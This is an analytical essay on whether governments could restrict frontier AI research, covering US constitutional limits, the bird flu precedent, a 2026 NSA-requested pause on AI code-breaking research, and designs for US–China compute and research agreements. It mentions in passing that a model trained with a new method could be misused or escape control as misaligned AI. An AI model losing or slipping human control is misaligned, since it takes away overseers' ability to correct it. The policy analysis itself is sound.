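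In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the Bernstein case to argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People read algorithms to learn from them, whereas only computers directly use the billions of raw numbers that make up the weights. Mark and Scher say the appeal court denied that object code, the version a machine runs, is speech, but the judges left that question open, which weakens the argument about weights. If Mark and Scher are right, American law gives the most protection to algorithms, which are the part of AI that is hardest to control in practice. A law against explaining a training method would face a serious constitutional challenge, while a law against releasing weights might not.

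### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011 over two papers on bird flu. One described an airborne H5N1 virus made in Rotterdam by Ron Fouchier, who later fought the Dutch export rules in court. The other, from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described similar work with a virus carrying one of H5N1's key genes. The American government had helped fund both projects, and it asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

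The journals held the papers back while governments looked, unsuccessfully, for a workable way to send the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board read revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

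Voluntary review delayed publication by about six months and kept nothing secret. It also began late, after Fouchier had described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The pause in experiments worked better, probably because few laboratories could do them and most depended on public money. Leading AI companies don't rely on research grants, so a government would need another way to influence them.

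### What the laboratories told the government

By 2026, AI systems had become good enough at mathematics to find flaws in codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and AI companies had been in private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

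On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, American officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the NSA, said the discovery was new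 and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who paused

Reports differ on which companies stopped their research and whether the government told them to. The first public sign was The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* on 30 November. *The New York Times* published a report on 3 December, which Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) summarises. Reuters published the most detailed account on 6 December, and Geo News reprinted it as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

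| Account | What it says about a pause |
|---|---|
| The Information, 30 November | OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography |
| *New York Times*, 3 December, in Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it |
| Joint statement, 5 December | Announces no pause, only restricted access to the findings and more safeguards on models |
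| VandeHei, 6 December | The administration asked the laboratories to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did |
| Reuters, 6 December, in Geo News | All three paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November |

Only Reuters reports that all three companies stopped. Its account relies on two anonymous sources, and only one of them gave the October date for Anthropic. The joint statement says in the present tense that the two companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. Anthropic also published four papers on another branch of cryptography on 30 November, although it may have finished that research before any pause began. The companies may have stopped some kinds of work and continued others. If a reported pause at three well-known companies leaves this much doubt, a rival government would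 have even more trouble confirming a pause.

The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The agency would see any significant code-breaking results first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s.

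### The argument over stopping

The first argument for restraint is that the world replaces its codes slowly. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a quick software patch can't remove them. Every affected system has to switch to a different code, and even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are hurrying, expect their own switch to last into the first half of 2027. Anyone who learned of a practical attack could use it against systems that hadn't yet switched. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work, and a result can't be stolen if nobody has produced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the authority to decide who sees such research and when.

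Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use. But she distinguishes delaying an announcement from slowing the discovery. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so halting those attempts would leave users relying on codes nobody had properly tested. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, though her reasoning is common among cryptographers. The joint statement cites her argument with approval, even though both companies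 had reportedly paused.

The disagreement depends largely on how an adversary is most likely to learn of a weakness. A pause protects everyone while they change their codes if the main danger is theft from an American laboratory, but it mostly deprives defenders of warning if foreign researchers are likely to find the same weakness themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that other laboratories with similar models could do the same.

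A pause also reduces any lead the American companies have. One of the Reuters sources said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The pause would then have used up about two-thirds of the lead, or less than a third if Chinese models are seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average. Both estimates of the lead measure general ability, and nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows who leads in code-breaking.

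Goldwasser's argument applies less well to research on training methods. Defenders who learn early that a code is weak can replace it, but a government that learns of a much more efficient way to train AI has no comparable fix, except perhaps lowering its compute limits. The worry about foreign researchers applies equally to both fields.

### Whether American law could classify AI research

A mandatory system would need a firmer legal basis than a request from the NSA. Mark and Scher favour the idea of the United States classifying AI research under a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, though they expect serious First Amendment problems.

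But classification would be a prior restraint, which means the government would stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. The first is an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system with procedural safeguards, which courts can accept. In a 1965 film censorship case, for example, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge and a justification from the censor for each refusal. Mark and Scher think a rule requiring approval before a company releases a model could qualify as this kind.

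Classifying research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge in the *Progressive* case found that an article on the hydrogen bomb met the standard, but no higher court reviewed that decision.

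A new training method would probably be a harder case for the government than a bomb design or a broken code. An attacker could use a practical method of breaking a current code as soon as it was published, whereas a better training method does harm only if someone obtains enough chips, trains a model with it and then misuses or loses control of that model. The government might persuade a judge that the final harm would be irreparable, but it would have difficulty showing that the harm was immediate. Mark and Scher accept that defending such a law may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI meets this test. They add that company research may get weaker protection than university research, which would help the government because companies do most of the leading work.

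Courts could also strike down a ban for being vague. Under American law, a criminal ban must tell people clearly enough what it forbids and must not leave enforcement to officials' whims. Mark and Scher expect the outcome to depend partly on how specific the rules are. A ban on "dangerous AI research" would probably fail. A list of particular techniques would give fair warning, but it would miss the unknown methods that most concern governments, and publishing it would reveal which ideas were worth pursuing.

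No existing agency could solve these problems by issuing its own regulation. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Emergency powers might cover a real crisis, but Mark and Scher want controls in place before one happens. They also warn that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. Congress could let an agency act faster, but rules made with less time for consultation and explanation would be easier to challenge.

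### Where a voluntary pause stops

Voluntary arrangements avoid much of this. The NSA needed no new law to approach three companies. In 1981 the agency had to persuade an academic field one author at a time, but these companies control the strongest American models, so a few conversations could affect much of the most advanced work, including work that nobody intended to publish. The companies and the government also kept the matter secret for months.

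This works as long as companies think cooperation serves them. They want good relations with a government that can buy their products or regulate them, and they don't want to be blamed for a collapse in online security. But a company that changed its mind could legally restart. If officials used threats to stop it, the arrangement might no longer count as voluntary. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that a Rhode Island commission had violated the First Amendment by pressuring booksellers with informal threats.

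Secrecy also makes voluntary controls hard to judge. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of its work on encryption. Companies outside the talks can't know which rules apply, and the public can't tell whether officials are preventing harm or protecting the NSA's ability to read other people's messages.

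Company staff may also resist. The Reuters sources say AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about the pause. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and a clearance requirement would force the companies to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. Officials could even classify some non-American cryptographers' own research and then forbid them to read it. Those researchers could take their skills to a foreign employer. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts say the controls would harm national security.

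Foreign laboratories have no obligation to join. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that they would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government ran into this limit in January 1987, when the patent office, at the US Army's request, put a secrecy order on an identification scheme by three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They were not American citizens, had done the work in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. Officials soon withdrew the order. Moonshot or DeepSeek would be equally free to ignore a request from the NSA, and only the Chinese government could stop them from publishing.

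## What different agreements could and could not constrain

A binding limit on both American and Chinese laboratories requires an agreement between their governments. The agreement could cover only large training runs, or it could also restrict experiments or whole areas of research. Governments could also keep methods secret from outsiders, or agree only to warn each other of rapid progress.

### Five designs

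| Design | What it limits | What remains free | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | The compute behind any one model | Experiments, research and small runs | A model stronger than anyone may legally train |
| Cap on all sizeable clusters | Training and experiments | Theory and tests on a few chips | More experiments than anyone else |
| Ban on specified research | Work on listed methods | Other research and existing models | Methods that rivals lack |
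| Shared secrecy | Publication and transfer to outsiders | The members' own research and training | Favours or money from whoever receives the secrets |
| Warning only | Undeclared large runs | Every run, once declared | A head start before rivals react |

A cap on large training runs interferes least with ordinary research. One version is the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Under such a cap, a laboratory could still run thousands of small experiments and apply what it learned to the largest legal run. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving even if the cap were below the compute developers commonly use.

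An agreement that caps every sizeable cluster would also slow experiments, but only if it limits how many chips researchers have. MIRI's draft treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100s to be registered, but its training rules would let owners carry out any number of runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. However, the treaty would let its executive council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, which would keep the supply for experiments from growing quickly. Hidden chips would be most valuable under this kind of limit, because everyone else would be short of chips.

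Of the five designs, only a research ban is meant to stop new methods from appearing. Scher and colleagues wrote their ban to cover work that a company splits across countries, for example by hiring someone in a second country to run experiments on chips in a third. Anyone who broke the ban could use the new method in a legal training run if inspectors didn't recognise the method.

Under shared secrecy, the least developed of the five designs, members would show one another their methods and hide them from everyone else. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *AI 2040 Plan A* wants part of this design, with only vetted people allowed access to the knowledge and spreading it treated as a serious crime. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. Semafor describes it as a call for the United States and China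 to pause frontier research temporarily. Plan A would instead make AI research transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports such transparency on the grounds that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them.

Secrecy could still slow a rival down. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread raises this to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity raises it only to 13.3 months. The model is illustrative, and it estimates the effect of keeping methods secret from a rival. If the rival is a member of the agreement, the leader has to hand over its methods, and secrecy protects it only against countries outside the agreement.

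*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a warning-only agreement. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors watch it, but the agreement would not ban runs of any size. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and did expect this would lose by giving warning. Monitors would also have to detect secret runs quickly, because discovering one after the developer has trained and copied the model would provide information but come too late to serve as a warning.

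### The limits in eight proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them (Wasil et al., Harack et al., Baker et al., and Scher and Thiergart) focus on verification and do not specify a compute limit. The table shows the other four, with limits on processing speed converted into the equivalent number of H100s at peak 16-bit speed.

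| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
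| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The lowest and highest compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, which is about six years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or three years if it grows tenfold each year. Suppose again that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At threefold growth, the 10^24 limit would block it for 4.2 years and the 10^25 limit for 2.1 years, while the 10^27 limit would never block it. If the capability takes 10^28 FLOP instead, even the 10^27 limit would block it for about two years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

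Speed limits can matter more than FLOP limits. At the Olmo team's efficiency, a cluster running at the top speed allowed by the proposal from Miotti and colleagues would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cluster running at the top speed Aguirre proposes would need about nine months.

Low limits are much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can detect most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A site with 10,000 needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, though a state could also disguise a larger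 one.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days and one of 10^25 in about a month. A run of 10^27 would take it nearly eight years. The highest limit is therefore the easiest to police at first, but this advantage shrinks as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same site could match the results of today's 10^27 run in about 15 weeks.

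The proposals also depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as compute meters built into chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some of the work has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own test system, which repeats declared computations on a rack of Nvidia chips.

### Limiting ideas or only their use

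One position is that governments can't control ideas and should limit only their use in large training runs. Baker and colleagues come closest to it, though they do not say that limits on research are impossible. Their verification scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue for controlling hardware and leave research bans to later work.

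The case for limiting compute is strong because a method harms nobody until someone trains a model with it, and for now training takes equipment that inspectors can find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's argument for Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute is in data centres large enough to declare. On this view, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly.

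Arms control offers a precedent for banning only what inspectors can check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes.

Underground testing then continued for decades, and AI research outside the large training runs would likewise continue. Better methods would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous run until the hardware fit in a building that inspectors can't find. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this, and expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of their scheme to fail as the threshold falls. They suggest studying how far a research ban could slow that decline.

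Scher and colleagues argue the opposite, that compute limits fail without research restrictions because better algorithms make up for the missing compute. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so few chips that no compute limit would affect them. They suspect that much more efficient methods exist, because people learn from far less data than current AI systems do.

The best argument against a research ban is that, if nobody can verify it, it mainly restrains honest researchers. Scher's catalogue contains no reliable way to find a small team with hidden chips. Plan A avoids this problem by keeping research visible, so governments can see how far methods have advanced. But open research also gives a covert project everyone else's discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods, though that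 figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

Which position is right depends largely on how long the agreement has to last. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a low compute cap that only has to hold for two or three years can leave research unrestricted, so governments don't have to police thousands of scientists. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues want to make possible, could not last if efficiency kept growing that fast. A research ban would slow progress even if some people broke it, partly because they would have fewer new results to copy.

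### Stored progress

Methods that researchers invent under a cap remain available when the cap ends. A country that leaves the agreement can apply them at once on whatever chips it has. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, on the 2023 debate over a six-month pause, explains the worry that algorithms and hardware both improve during a pause, so AI could jump forward afterwards. AI researchers often call this worry "overhang".

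Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP for five years while efficiency triples every year. At the end, methods are 3^5 = 243 times as efficient. A country that then leaves and trains a model with 10^26 FLOP gets the equivalent of

243 × 10^26 ≈ 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP

with the methods available at the start. That is 24,300 times the largest run the agreement allowed on its first day.

Only part of that gain would come as a surprise, because developers would have used the new methods in legal runs all along. The last legal models would already benefit from the 243-fold improvement. Leaving the agreement would add the hundredfold increase in compute, and perhaps a further gain if some of the new methods work best in large models. If the agreement had banned all training but allowed research, the whole gain would arrive all at once.

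Chips made during the agreement would enlarge the jump. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months, and so grows 1,024-fold in five years. The table shows this growth multiplied by the improvement in methods.

| Growth in efficiency a year | Better methods after five years | Better methods and 1,024 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 4.5-fold | 4,600-fold |
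| Threefold | 243-fold | 249,000-fold |
| Tenfold | 100,000-fold | 102 million-fold |

Without an agreement, effective compute growing 15-fold a year would rise about 760,000-fold in five years. With threefold growth in efficiency, a country that broke out of an agreement and used all the new chips would still be behind where the leaders would have been without one. The danger is that it could make several years of progress in the few months it takes to train a model, before anyone had studied the systems in between.

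*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which a pause that begins early enough could reduce total risk, even if no one learns anything about safety during it. The developer resumes with more compute and so spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. This result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster than that, the rapid catch-up could make the pause harmful.

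### How large the jump would be

The 243-fold figure assumes that research continues at full speed, which it probably wouldn't. People put little effort into a technology whose development has stopped, as a commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argues, and later progress depends on how much effort they put in once it resumes. If a research ban cut frontier research to 1 to 10% of its full level, as Scher guesses, five years would improve methods by a factor of only 1.7 to 6 under the square-root rule. Under a cap on training alone, though, companies could still sell AI services and would have a strong incentive to pay for more efficient training.

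History gives mixed evidence on whether a technology catches up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks at the land speed record, which stopped advancing in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Significant progress did not resume until 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years without quite returning to its earlier trend. Another pause in the record produced no catch-up. A car's speed depends heavily on the power of its engine, so designers could benefit from engine work done for other purposes. Better chips built for permitted uses could help AI developers in the same way.

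Developers would also have no large runs to learn from. Methods developed over five years and tested only in small models would contain many hidden faults like the one DeepSeek found in hyper-connections. The first large run after a breakout might fail and have to start again. This would probably delay the jump by only months, since a developer with plenty of chips could test the methods at increasing sizes, and AI systems might find the faults faster than people do.

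Joint control of chips could delay a breakout for much longer. Without it, a government could seize the registered data centres on its territory. By the same rough estimate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days. Finke describes proposals in which each side holds a key to the other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding the key. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that can resist secret tampering by a capable state. Their draft would let the executive council switch chips off remotely, but the United States or China could veto a shutdown of its own chips. It also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

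Destroying the chips and shutting down the factories would give more protection. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that progress stored up under a limit on training compute doesn't matter if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it. Even then, better methods would allow developers to train more capable models under a fixed cap.

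### How long each design could last

The table estimates how long each design would hold if the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Like the first row, the cluster cap and the research ban limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The cluster cap also cuts research compute to a tenth, and the ban cuts total research effort to between 1% and 10%. The estimates use the square-root rule to convert these cuts into slower progress. The warning agreement requires developers to declare runs above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which two of the proposals start licensing. It works until the capability can be trained with 10^25 FLOP or less.

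| Design | Slow progress (1.35-fold a year) | Fast progress (tenfold a year) | Automated research | What needs renegotiating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | 15 years | 2 years | 16 months | The FLOP limit |
| Cap on all sizeable clusters | Decades | 6 years | 4 years | Cluster size and total chips |
| Ban on specified research | Decades | 6 to 20 years | 4 to 13 years | The list of forbidden methods |
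| Warning only | 8 years | 1 year | 11 months | The reporting threshold |

The table has no row for shared secrecy because it doesn't slow the members. It would delay outsiders until someone leaked a method or they discovered it independently, which in AI has often taken only months. Members would have to renegotiate whom to admit and what to keep secret.

The figures for automated research use the average of published estimates of returns to research. If returns are lower when compute is fixed, the 16 months could extend to about nine years. The figures for the cluster cap and the research ban are the least certain, because they assume that a shortage of compute would slow AI systems doing research as much as it slows people. The ban would also have to cover research by AI systems, including any running on hidden chips.

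Growing stocks of chips can shorten an agreement's life even if nobody invents anything. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries pause but keep adding compute, so the later a follower secretly restarts, the more compute it can use. The time it needs to catch the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the agreement to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspections that took ten months to discover the violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the start.

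With its chosen values, the model also estimates that after 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to its members. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't start at all. These dates depend on invented payoffs. Research inspections will never catch everyone, but in the model, a 32% chance of discovering a secret restart in time is enough to make it unattractive at the start of the pause, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

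MIRI's draft allows some limits to change quickly. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can alter the FLOP thresholds, the maximum size of unregistered clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China can veto the change, so whichever of them benefited from the old limit could restore it. Full review conferences take place only every three years. Over that period, efficiency would grow 27-fold if it tripled each year and 1,000-fold if it grew tenfold each year, so many of the changes needed between conferences would have to be made through the emergency procedure.

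An agreement's exit terms need as much care as its limits. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a rapid restart.

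Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and the START nuclear treaty six months. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. But a withdrawing member would already have data centres, and four months could be enough to train a model using methods it had stored over five years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.
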